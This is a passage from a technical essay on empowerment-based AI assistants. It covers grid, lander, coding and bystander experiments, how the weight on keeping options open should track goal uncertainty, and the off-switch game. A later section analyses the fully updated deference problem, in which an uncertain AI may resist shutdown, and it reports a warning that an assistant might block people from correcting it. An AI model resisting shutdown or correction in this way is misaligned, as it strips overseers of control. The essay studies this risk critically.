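Outcomes that nobody cares about weaken this guarantee too. Ji and colleagues extend the theorem to uneven and correlated rewards by multiplying the bound by the smallest standard deviation of any combination of rewards, scaled so that it equals 1 under the original prior. If people always value two particular states equally, the difference between those two rewards never varies, so the smallest standard deviation is zero. The guarantee then disappears, even if they can also choose among a dozen rooms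 that they value very differently.

This theorem holds for any discount rate, but it does not supersede the one in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* because it does not cover people who make mistakes. Ji and colleagues cite the earlier paper as an example of using empowerment for assistance, not as a result they are correcting, and they describe the formal link between empowerment and adaptation as a longstanding open problem. For people who make mistakes, the bound based on consistency is a better foundation, but it requires the possible goals to be exactly the final states, and it measures information about the goal instead of empowerment.

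## How have empowerment and goal inference compared in experiments?

Giving weight to an empowerment bonus is justified when the failures it prevents matter more than the delay it causes. Experiments can measure both because the experimenter knows people's goals and can count how often they reach them and how many steps they take.

### A block on the goal

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in 2020 on a small grid. A simulated person heads straight for a goal square but starts out hemmed in by blocks too heavy to push. The assistant can see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can slide a block into a free neighbouring square. A trial fails if the person has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

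One assistant infers the goal from a list of candidate squares, updating its probabilities after each of the person's moves. The other has no list and tries to raise the person's empowerment. It estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible futures, counting the different arrangements of person and blocks in which they end, and taking the logarithm of that count. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals. In one scenario, the person stands at the centre of the grid with a block on each side. In the other, two blocks trap the person in a corner.

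| Assistant | Success, centre | Average steps, centre | Success, corner | Average steps, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidates including the goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Inference, two candidates without the goal | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Spread of final positions in place of empowerment | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
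| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

The averages leave out failed trials, which is why inference over every square looks so fast.

Inference fails when the assistant is wrong or unsure about the goal and clears a path by pushing a block onto the square the person wants. The person walks up to the block and waits beside it. Waiting gives this assistant no further evidence, so it leaves the block there until time runs out. The empowerment assistant has no mistaken belief to act on, and it always let the person through. At the centre, it took nearly twice as many steps as inference with a good list, and in the corner it took about a fifth more.

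That delay is worth accepting only if the list lacks the true goal often enough. Suppose reaching the goal scores 1, each step on the way subtracts 0.01 and a failed trial scores nothing. At the centre of the grid, empowerment then scores 0.952. Inference over two candidates scores 0.974 if the goal is on the list and 0.532 if it isn't, so inference does better only if the list contains the goal at least 95% of the time. If each step subtracts 0.05, the threshold falls to 73%. In the corner, where a bad list does less damage, the thresholds are 89% with the smaller step penalty and 36% with the larger one. Whether an assistant should ignore empowerment can therefore depend on the part of the grid.

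Part of the gap may come from the particular inference method. When every square is a candidate, the list includes the goal, and a person stopping beside a block is strong evidence that the goal is under it. An assistant could use that evidence if its model of people covered waiting. Du and colleagues instead suggest switching to empowerment once inference stalls, though they did not test this combination. Raising the empowerment of someone stuck beside a block means moving the block, which uncovers the goal. If the combination works, empowerment would be useful as a fallback, while a constant bonus would slow down all the trials in which inference was going well.

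### Landing with a copilot

The lunar-lander experiment did combine empowerment with a task reward. Both the pilot and the copilot control the craft, but only the pilot can see the landing site. The copilot earns reward for landing there and has to infer the site from the pilot's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues compared a copilot trained on that reward alone with one that also earned a bonus for varied final positions, which they used as a stand-in for empowerment.

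The first tests used simulated pilots with different faults. One pilot pressed a wrong control 30% of the time, and the empowerment bonus raised its rate of successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. Another repeated its previous action 85% of the time, and its success rate fell slightly with the bonus, from 38.4% to 37.3%. The bonus's benefit depended heavily on the kind of mistake the pilot made.

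The search for the best coefficient also used simulated pilots. Du and colleagues then used the best value, 0.001, in a study with 20 people. After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with each copilot. Participants didn't know how the two copilots differed, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. People landed successfully 17% of the time with the plain copilot and 33% of the time with the one that earned the bonus.

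This is good evidence that a small empowerment bonus can help real people, but not that empowerment beats goal inference. The plain copilot had to learn to infer the pilot's intentions as a by-product of learning to land, which Du and colleagues call incredibly challenging. None of the copilots compared with the empowerment one had an explicit list of landing sites and a probability for each.

The empowerment bonus also suited the task unusually well. A slow, upright craft can reach more places than a tumbling one, and landing at any site requires a slow, upright craft. Raising empowerment therefore helps with every goal a pilot could have, but only up to a point. Landing itself lowers empowerment, because a landed craft can no longer reach other places, so a copilot with too high an empowerment coefficient hovers instead of landing.

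Participants said that the copilot with the bonus steadied the craft but left them less control over the sideways thrusters, though most could manage with this. They landed twice as often with the bonus but did not clearly feel more in control. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control of the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. The clearest survey result was that the copilot made parts of the task easier.

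### More blocks and simulated cooks

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues used the same grid with more blocks. Their assistant estimates effective empowerment by learning to predict how each of the person's actions changes the states that follow. With two blocks, it ended up about level with the 2020 method of Du and colleagues, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest version.

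Myers and colleagues then ran tests in Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. The assistant moves ingredients and dishes around for a simulated cook, a program that imitates recorded play. They compared the assistant with other methods, including reward inference, which infers a reward function from the cook's behaviour and then pursues it.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
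|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment earned the most reward in every kitchen, but the last column weakens the comparison with reward inference. Reward inference did about as well as an assistant that acted at random in two kitchens and 30 points worse in the third, so any reward function it had recovered was of little use. The experiment therefore shows that effective empowerment was easier to learn in this game than one form of reward inference, but not how much empowerment adds when an assistant has inferred the goal well, which a designer needs to know to set λ.

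In an example from Myers and colleagues, an empowerment-based assistant waits for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then adds another. It doesn't add to a second pot that is nearly full, because its objective is to increase the effect of the cook's own actions. This helps if the cook has a reason for starting a new pot, but it is wasteful if the cook hasn't noticed the nearly full one.

Looking ahead also matters. Myers and colleagues trained a version that always took the action that gave the most immediate empowerment, and it did far worse on the grid. An assistant may have to move one block now to open a path several moves later, so a bonus only for options at the next step can help little, however heavily it is weighted.

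Myers and colleagues acknowledge that all the people in these experiments were simulated. That matters more for this method than for most, because effective empowerment depends on how a person really behaves.

### Stopping where a decision begins

Ellis and colleagues, including all five people who wrote the 2024 paper, next tried the idea with programmers. They built a coding assistant to write code that anyone would write the same way and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Such predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant can write it without taking a choice away.

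To teach this, they took finished programs, cut each at a random point, and asked a language model how probable the rest of the text was. From the cut, they kept the longest continuation that satisfied

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η.

The left-hand side measures surprise in bits, and η is the amount of surprise the designer allows. Suppose the next ten pieces of text are each 99% predictable, and an even choice between two designs follows. The ten pieces add 0.145 bits in total, and the choice adds one bit. With η = 0.32 the continuation must end before that choice, but with η = 4 it can include up to three such choices. The assistant then trained on these continuations, each with a stop signal at the end, to learn to stop in similar places by itself.

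Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32 for tests with a simulated programmer and to 4 for a study with real ones. They chose 4 because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it, so this value came from trial and error, much as the lander's coefficient did. It allowed over twelve times as much surprise as the value used in the simulated tests.

In the simulated tests, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then had to add a little code of its own. The baselines were the untrained assistant, with or without a limit on suggestion length, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and the small model Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems when the assistant followed the predictability rule and 7.0% with the best baseline. With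 a larger Llama model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%.

The share of suggestions a programmer accepted was a poor guide to how useful the assistant was. The larger Llama programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten pieces of text and only 32% from the assistant that followed the rule, yet it solved far fewer problems with the untrained one. Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that rewards correct programs but deducts points for every piece of text the programmer has to read or write. The assistant that followed the rule scored highest on that measure too.

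In the study with real people, 18 programmers each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant followed the rule, and the other was an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 pieces of text at a time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| Measure | Predictability rule | Untrained, limited length |
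|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These averages imply that each participant accepted fewer suggestions from the preferred assistant than from the other (about 17, compared with 21), but also rejected far fewer (about 190, compared with 310). Participants also tended to find the preferred assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance.

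The study supports holding back at decision points, at least for short competition problems, which Ellis and colleagues say differ considerably from everyday code. It doesn't compare empowerment with goal inference, since none of the competing assistants kept explicit probabilities over what the programmer was trying to build. The winning assistant was itself instructed to infer what the programmer wanted next, and the rule governed how far it should act on that guess.

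This makes the predictability rule quite different from a fixed bonus for open options. The threshold η stays fixed, but the assistant writes more where it can predict the programmer more confidently. A better predictor would predict more of the text confidently and so write longer stretches with the same η.

### Who else is in the room

All these tests involve one person and one assistant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) added a bystander who shares the grid but whom the assistant is not instructed to help. They generated 400 layouts and compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acts at random.

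An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal. In another, the bystander started out shut in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no use for that corner.

Pursuing the user's goal directly was worse for bystanders, with losses in 49% to 96% of layouts. The assistant could observe the user's goal in these runs, so mistaken inference doesn't explain the losses. The 96% figure comes from a version where the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander to stop it getting in the way. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, since its estimates of the user's options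 already assumed that the bystander wandered at random.

In another 110 layouts, the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also lowered the user's reward. A designer who wants to protect bystanders this way also has to choose a weight for the bystander's empowerment, and the argument that justifies λ by uncertainty about the user's goal doesn't help with that choice.

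### What the experiments held fixed

The people in these studies want to reach a square, land a craft, serve a dish or finish a program, and none of them asks the assistant to close off an option. The experiments therefore can't show how an empowerment bonus affects someone who makes that request, such as a person who wants less access to social media in the evening.

Digital wellbeing researchers study people who set limits on their own later choices, but they don't measure empowerment. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes tools that enforce such limits. Weak limits, such as iPhone time limits, are easy to ignore. Strong limits reduce screen time more, but they often frustrate people into abandoning the tool. The weak limit would always score higher on a count of available options, even when the person had asked for the strong one.

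The experiments also did not test a weight on empowerment that depends on the posterior over goals. The copilot's coefficient was 0.001 whether the pilot's inputs pointed clearly to one site or to none. The assistants tested by Myers and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues either maximised empowerment or pursued a goal, and never switched from one to the other as evidence came in. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues still described empowerment-based assistance as a line of work that leaves out the person's goals.

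*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) ties the amount of help to the posterior over goals, without an empowerment term. The robot works out what it would do for each possible goal and averages these actions, weighted by the goals' probabilities. With one door to the left and one to the right, it pushes neither way while the doors are equally likely. Once the left door has a probability of 0.8, it pushes left with 60% of its full strength. Uncertainty alone therefore reduces its help. But averaging can also fail. If the robot has to move forward to reach either door, it will head for the wall between them.

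*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to a learned version of the missing weight. One part of a neural network infers the goal, and another uses the probabilities of all the possible goals to choose how far the robot's commands should replace the person's. The system's reported advantage is largest when uncertainty is high, which is also when an empowerment bonus ought to help most. A fair test of the bonus would therefore have to compare it with a system like this one, rather than with an assistant that acts on its best guess about the goal.

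*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) addresses the problem that made inference fail on the grid, where the person's goal was missing from the robot's list of candidates. Its robot keeps proposing new candidate goals while the person steers. It scores each candidate by how closely the help the robot would give for that goal matches the person's own commands, and it allows for the possibility that it has not yet proposed the right goal. Such a robot could recover from a bad list without any measure of empowerment. However, it still acts on the single most probable goal as if it were certain, so it could still make the kind of mistake that put a block on the goal in 2020.

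## Should the weight shrink as goal inference improves?

The hallway with two doors is simple enough to work out how the empowerment weight should change as the assistant learns more about the person's goal.

As before, the room the person wants is worth 1 to them and the other room 0. If the assistant unlocks both doors, the delay from walking reduces the person's reward by *c*. Carrying them to the room it thinks they want avoids this delay, but the assistant's best guess is right only with probability *p*. The expected reward is *p* for carrying and 1 − *c* for unlocking, so unlocking is better whenever *c* is less than 1 − *p*, the assistant's chance of being wrong.

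A planner that treats its best guess as certain scores carrying at 1 and unlocking at 1 − *c*, so it always carries, even when unlocking is better. An empowerment bonus can correct this mistake. Unlocking gives the person one more bit of empowerment than carrying does, so with a weight of λ per bit, the planner unlocks whenever λ exceeds *c*. This matches the correct rule if λ = 1 − *p*.

| Probability that the best guess is right | Correct λ | Mistakes if λ is always 0.1 | Largest possible loss |
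|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Carries the person when *c* is between 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | None | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Makes the person walk when *c* is between 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.09 |

Suppose λ is fixed at 0.1. If walking reduces the reward by 0.3 and the assistant has no idea which room the person wants, it carries them, for an expected reward of 0.5, when unlocking would have given 0.7. If walking reduces the reward by 0.05 and the assistant is 99% sure which room they want, it makes them walk, which gives 0.95 when carrying them would have given 0.99.

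No other fixed value avoids both errors. If every walking cost between 0 and 1 is equally common, the fixed λ with the smallest average loss equals the assistant's average chance of being wrong. If the assistant is 50% sure half the time and 99% sure the other half, this λ is 0.255, which is about half the correct weight in the first case and 25 times the correct weight in the second. A coefficient that designers find by trial and error, like the one for the lunar lander, is at best such a compromise.

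### The value of perfect information

In this example, 1 − *p* is the value of perfect information, which is the expected reward the assistant would gain by learning the goal before choosing an outcome. In general it is

Σ p(g) × max over x of u_g(x) − max over x of Σ p(g) × u_g(x).

The first term is Kreps's formula for the value of a menu. The second is the best the assistant can do if it must pick one outcome for all goals. Handing the choice to someone who knows the goal has the same effect as learning it, so the difference between the two terms is also the value an open menu adds. If a planner would otherwise value an open menu at no more than its single best outcome, the whole bonus for that menu, λ times the number of bits, should equal the value of perfect information.

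With eight equally likely rooms, that value is 7/8 and the person's empowerment is 3 bits, so λ should be 0.29 per bit. If the posterior probability of one room later rises to 99%, the value falls to 0.01 and λ falls to 0.003, although the eight open doors still give the person 3 bits of empowerment.

When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of perfect information about the person's goal is at most 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely goal. The assistant can always choose the best outcome for that goal. If the person does have it, perfect information would add nothing to the reward. The person has a different goal with probability 1 − *p*, and in that case the information would add at most 1.

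This limit is at most half the entropy of the posterior, in bits. If *p* is at least 1/2, the posterior has at least as much entropy as a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The coin's entropy equals 2(1 − *p*) when *p* is 1/2 or 1, and is larger in between. If *p* is below 1/2, the posterior's entropy is at least −log₂ *p*, which is larger than 2(1 − *p*).

A designer can therefore cap the bonus knowing only the range of the rewards. If the posterior has 0.2 bits of entropy, the whole bonus should be at most 0.1, even for a 10-bit menu like the mat with 1,024 marked spots. The cap is exact for two equally likely rooms but loose when the assistant is fairly sure. At *p* = 0.9, the cap is 0.23 but the correct bonus is 0.1, and at *p* = 0.99, the cap is 0.04 but the correct bonus is 0.01.

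Uncertainty about the goal doesn't always justify a large bonus. Suppose a person values the room they prefer at 1 and the other at 0.9. If the assistant thinks either room is equally likely to be the preferred one, its posterior has a full bit of entropy, but carrying the person into either room gives them 0.95 on average. Perfect information would add only 0.05, so a delay isn't worth imposing if it loses the person more than that.

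In shared control, the corresponding idea is that a robot should take over more of the work as it becomes surer of the goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* presents this as a theorem, but its stated assumptions don't guarantee it. In an example adapted from that paper, a person reaches for either a large water glass or a small pill bottle. Suppose the robot should supply 20% of the motion for the glass and 80% for the bottle, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal share. If the two goals are equally likely, the best share is 50%. If the robot then becomes certain that the person wants the glass, it should cut its share to 20%, so it helps less as its uncertainty falls. The value of perfect information still shrinks, from 0.09 at even odds to 0.004 when the robot is 99% sure. The theorem's conclusion is right when the robot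 holds back because it might help with the wrong goal, as in the hallway.

### Assistants that need no bonus

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that a robot can have a reason to leave people in charge without any reward for doing so. Their robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, a person who knows how good the plan is for them either allows it or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and the robot is uncertain about the plan's value, U. Compared with the better of the other two actions, waiting gains

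average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0),

which is the value of perfect information for a choice between acting and stopping.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the robot gains 0.40σ by waiting. The gain falls to 0.083σ if the mean is one standard deviation above zero, and to 0.0085σ if it is two standard deviations above. The gain also disappears as σ goes to zero. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, without anyone adjusting a weight.

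Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain why many planners miss this incentive. A planner that cannot learn anything more about the reward can replace its uncertainty with the average reward without changing its best action. This shortcut fails when someone who knows the reward will act later, because their choice will depend on information that the average leaves out.

An assistant that does predict the person's later choice scores unlocking at 1 − *c* and carrying at *p*. This comparison is already correct, so its λ should be zero. Adding a bonus of 1 − *p* would count the benefit of the open door twice, and the assistant would accept delays of up to 2(1 − *p*). For example, if *p* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.15, carrying scores 0.90 and unlocking scores 0.85. The bonus of 0.1 raises the score for unlocking to 0.95, so the assistant unlocks the door when it should carry.

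*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which such an assistant preserves a person's options without a bonus. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

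One version of the robot assumes that people choose where to put their block without thinking about how the robot will react. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place theirs at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds that the person wants the wide shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a probability of 0.2, the probability rises to one third. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot completes it by putting its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. The person's choice doesn't change the result, so they have no empowerment over it.

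The other version assumes that people do anticipate the robot's reaction. Someone who wants the tall shape would start on top, since that leaves no doubt about their goal. A block at the side must therefore mean the wide shape, and the robot responds by placing a second block at the side. The person can now get either shape, which gives them one bit of empowerment and earns the full reward whichever shape they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this strategy "maximally empowering", although the robot maximises only expected reward.

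An empowerment bonus would also have corrected the first robot's choice. The robot estimated that answering a side block with another side block loses 0.4 on average and gives the person one bit of empowerment, so any λ above 0.4 would have been enough. But the bonus would be compensating for a poor model of how people communicate, and it is unnecessary with the better model.

This game is easy to solve exactly because each goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty. In most assistance problems, the robot would have to plan for every belief it might later hold, which takes too long when someone is waiting for help. Designers therefore use approximations, and a bonus can replace the value an approximation leaves out.

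One such shortcut applies when the assistant itself will learn the goal later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an assistant that has a fixed chance *r* of learning the true goal at each step. They proved that, until then, it should maximise the average reward plus a bonus for how well it could later serve each possible goal. The weight on that bonus is *r*/(1 − *r*), the odds of learning the goal at any given step. This is 0.01 for a 1% chance, 0.11 for a 10% chance and 1 for a 50% chance.

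This weight rises when the assistant is more likely to learn the goal, whereas λ in the hallway falls when the assistant already knows more about it. Both results make sense, because keeping options open is valuable only if someone doesn't yet know the goal and will learn it in time to use them. Suppose the assistant can wait in the hallway for the person to name a room, and each step of waiting reduces the remaining reward by 1%. If the chance of hearing the room named is 10% per step, the assistant should wait unless it is already more than 92% sure which room the person wants. If the chance is 1%, it should wait only when the odds are almost even, and if the chance is 0.1%, it should act at once.

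Turner and colleagues' weight, *r*/(1 − *r*), goes to zero as the chance of hearing a correction goes to zero. They mistakenly write that it goes to infinity, and conclude that an assistant should be more cautious the later it expects correction. Their theorem gives the correct limit, in which an assistant that will never learn more can do no better than maximise the average reward. The theorem is also about the assistant's options, not the person's. Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant in a shared environment might protect its own options by preventing people from correcting it.

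These results assume that whoever chooses later chooses well. If the person finds the room they want with probability *q*, unlocking is worth *q* − *c* and the correct bonus is *q* − *p*, which is negative when the assistant's guess is more reliable than the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also warns of the opposite risk, that a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

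### When the weight should rise again

The rule λ = 1 − *p* depends on the current posterior, so the weight can go up as well as down. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the person wants the left room, but the person then keeps leaning right. As before, people lean towards the room they want 80% of the time. The first lean raises λ from 0.01 to 0.04, the second to 0.14 and the third to 0.39. After the fourth, the right room is the better guess, with a probability of 0.72, and λ falls to 0.28.

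New evidence cannot make the assistant's best guess worse on average, because the assistant can always keep its old guess. The weight should therefore shrink on average as inference improves. But a designer who lowers λ on a fixed schedule would leave it at 0.01 throughout this example, even when the assistant had almost no idea which room the person wanted.

People also change their minds partway through a task. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that looks for such changes. The robot keeps several lists of the person's past actions, and the actions in each list could all belong to one recipe. If someone who seems to be making a salad picks up chocolate, and no recipe fits any of the lists any more, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then drops past actions, starting with those that the fewest recipes use, until the rest fit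 a recipe again, so chopped vegetables can still count towards a stew. In tests with up to 30 recipes, the robot identified the new goal faster than the three methods used for comparison.

A designer could use the same signal to raise λ. The robot in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* does something similar by returning full control to the person when their commands match none of the goals it has proposed.

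The rule also depends on *p* being accurate. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) found that when a system predicted people's next everyday actions, its raw confidence often didn't match its accuracy. Recalibrating the confidence reduced this mismatch by about a factor of ten without affecting accuracy. Their assistive device then acts only above a confidence threshold, which in the hallway would be 1 − *c*. An assistant that reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time sets λ to 0.01 when it should be 0.1. If walking reduces the reward by 0.05, the assistant carries the person and loses 0.05 of expected reward.

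Smoothing the estimates over time can make this worse. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) reports that smoothing made goal estimates steadier but less well calibrated, and that it could delay the response to a real change of intent. The paper still favours stable estimates, because operators fight less with an assistant that behaves consistently. But the delay is harmful when setting λ, because it keeps the weight low when it should rise.

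### What should remain when the assistant is nearly sure

In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot's share of control starts to grow once its confidence passes a threshold, but the person always keeps a minimum share. The argument from uncertainty can justify a minimum for λ too, if the assistant might be wrong in ways its posterior doesn't show.

Suppose the person's goal is missing from the assistant's list with probability ε (the Greek letter epsilon), as happened in some of the experiments with blocks. If *p* is the probability that the best guess is right when the list is complete, the overall probability is only (1 − ε)*p*. The correct weight is then

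λ = 1 − (1 − ε)*p*,

which never falls below ε. With ε at 0.05, the weight is 0.525 when *p* is 0.5, 0.145 when *p* is 0.9 and about 0.06 when *p* is 0.99.

This formula assumes that unlocking the doors serves every goal missing from the list. Unlocking them does serve someone who wants to stay in the hallway and read the notice, but not someone who wants to enter a third room that remains locked. If open doors help with only half of the missing goals, the minimum is ε/2.

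The assistant can't calculate ε from its own posterior, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1. A designer could estimate ε from past cases in which the assistant was almost certain, by counting how often people turned out to want something else. This takes a lot of data, because even if the assistant made no errors in 300 such cases, ε could still be about 1%. An assistant with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right about 5% of the time.

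Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an assistant can know a person's goal exactly and still lack a fact about the world. For example, only the person may know that someone has just painted the left room. So *p* should be the probability that the assistant's choice would turn out best for the person, which can be lower than the probability that it has identified their goal.

Goals also change after the assistant has learned them. If each person has a 1% chance of changing their goal in any week, 41% will have changed it at least once within a year. How much this matters depends on how long the assistant's action closes off the alternatives. The chance that someone's goal changes during ten minutes in a room is about one in 100,000. But if the assistant commits them to something for a year, and nobody returns to an earlier goal, the commitment won't match their goal about 22% of the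 time on average. Being able to choose again could then be worth up to 0.22, even if the first guess was certainly right. The weight should therefore be higher for actions that are hard to reverse.

Human goals change at different rates. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger can change what people want within hours, while priorities shift over a lifetime and values differ between generations. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change in every round. In its model, the assistant sees both players' actions and the resulting reward, but not the preference behind it, so it can't tell what reward a different action would have produced.

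### Fully updated deference

If λ depends on the assistant's confidence, so does a person's influence over it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure of its objective has a reason to let people stop or redirect it, because they know something about the objective that it doesn't. But it can also observe them, update on everything it learns and then act without them. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off even while it is uncertain, because it expects to do better by staying on and learning more.

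One reply is that deference should disappear once the assistant has learned the right goal. If its list of possible goals includes the true one and its model of people is accurate, an assistant that is 99.9% sure will be wrong only once in a thousand cases, and deferring in the other 999 would be wasteful. On this view, the problem lies in the list or the model, not the updating.

That is correct, but an assistant with a bad list of candidate goals or a bad model of how people choose can become just as confident. The robot that always completed the tall shape, for example, updated correctly on a wrong assumption about how people choose, and the person could do nothing to correct it. When an assistant becomes confident for bad reasons, the rule λ = 1 − *p* removes protection for the person's options just when they need them, leaving only the minimum weight ε.

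That protection can disappear if the designer updates ε like any other belief. Suppose the designer adds "something else" to the list of goals with a probability of 5%, and each move the person makes has a probability of 80% under the leading goal and 50% under "something else". After ten such moves, the probability of "something else" falls to about 0.05%, even though an unlisted goal might have produced the same moves. An estimate of ε based on the assistant's past errors doesn't shrink this way, because one person's behaviour has little effect on it, even when that behaviour seems to fit the model.

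A minimum weight still provides only limited protection. With ε at 0.05, an assistant that is sure of its guess carries the person whenever walking would reduce the reward by more than 0.05. A designer who wants people to always be able to stop the assistant would need a separate rule, because the argument from uncertainty only justifies weighing options against reward.

### Following confidence or ignoring goals

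Kanwal and Tran defend a weight that shrinks as confidence grows. They want designers to govern how AI systems influence people's changing preferences, and the last of their five proposed conditions is that a system should increasingly favour keeping a person's options open as its confidence in its estimate of their preferences falls.

The formula λ = 1 − (1 − ε)*p* behaves this way, but Kanwal and Tran don't propose a formula. They express each of the other four conditions as an inequality and describe this one only in words, so it doesn't determine how much reward to give up for an extra option.

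They do identify a problem with estimating ε from past cases. People often come to value something more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. Suppose an assistant persuades an undecided person to try the left room, and the person later says they like it. This doesn't show the assistant had identified their goal, because they might have come to like the right room just as much. Counting such cases as successes would make ε look too small.

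Heitzig and Potham defend the opposite approach, in which the assistant ignores people's actual goals. They want to find out whether such an assistant can be both safe and useful. In the hallway, their measure of power gives the two rooms equal weight whatever the person does. If walking reduces the chance of success from 1 to 1 − *c*, and the exponent ζ is 1, carrying scores log₂ 1 and unlocking scores log₂ 2(1 − *c*). The assistant therefore unlocks whenever *c* is below 0.5, as if its best guess were never more than 50% likely to be right.

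An assistant that ignores goals can't become overconfident about one, but it wastes good evidence. If walking reduces the reward by 0.3, this assistant makes everyone walk, for a reward of 0.7. An assistant that is 99% sure of the person's goal, and whose confidence is accurate, would carry the person and get an expected reward of 0.99. Ignoring goals does better in this case only if guesses made with 99% confidence are right less than 70% of the time.

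Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground. The assistant could weight each goal by its current probability, rather than adding up all goals equally, and update those probabilities as it observes the person. With ζ at 1, carrying scores log₂ *p* and unlocking scores log₂ (1 − *c*), so the assistant unlocks exactly when 1 − *p* exceeds *c*. This is the correct rule, and it needs no separate λ. With ζ at 2, the value they favour, the assistant accepts a delay only up to 1 − √*p*, which is 0.29 for *p* = 0.5, 0.05 for *p* = 0.9 and 0.005 for *p* = 0.99. These limits are roughly half the justified limit of 1 − *p*.

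They would also let the assistant unlearn, so that its probabilities drift back towards the prior. By adjusting the rates of learning and unlearning, they could get anything from a purely empowering agent to a pure assistant. Evidence about how often people change their minds could set the unlearning rate. If people who want one of two rooms have a 1% chance each week of switching to the other, the assistant should move its probabilities 2% of the way back towards even odds every week. After a year without new evidence, an assistant that began certain would be 67% sure, and the corresponding λ would be 0.33. That 33% is less than the 41% of people who would have changed their minds at least once, because some of them would have changed back.

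## Why does a wish for fewer options break the argument?

In the previous section, the empowerment weight shrank towards zero as the assistant learned the person's goal. For some people, the weight should be negative. For example, a diner who knows in the morning that she wants salad for lunch might ask her assistant to book a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers. She has what is called a commitment preference, because she prefers the menu {salad} to the menu {salad, burger} even though both include salad.

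In *Temptation and Self-Control*, the economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) describe a diner choosing between a vegetarian lunch and a hamburger. In the morning, when she isn't hungry, she prefers the vegetarian lunch, but she expects to crave the hamburger at lunchtime.

### No prior over goals can represent her

Kreps's formula, V, averages the reward of the best item on a menu over the goals the person might have. Let B be a menu that contains every item in menu A. For every goal g,

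max over x in B of u_g(x) ≥ max over x in A of u_g(x),

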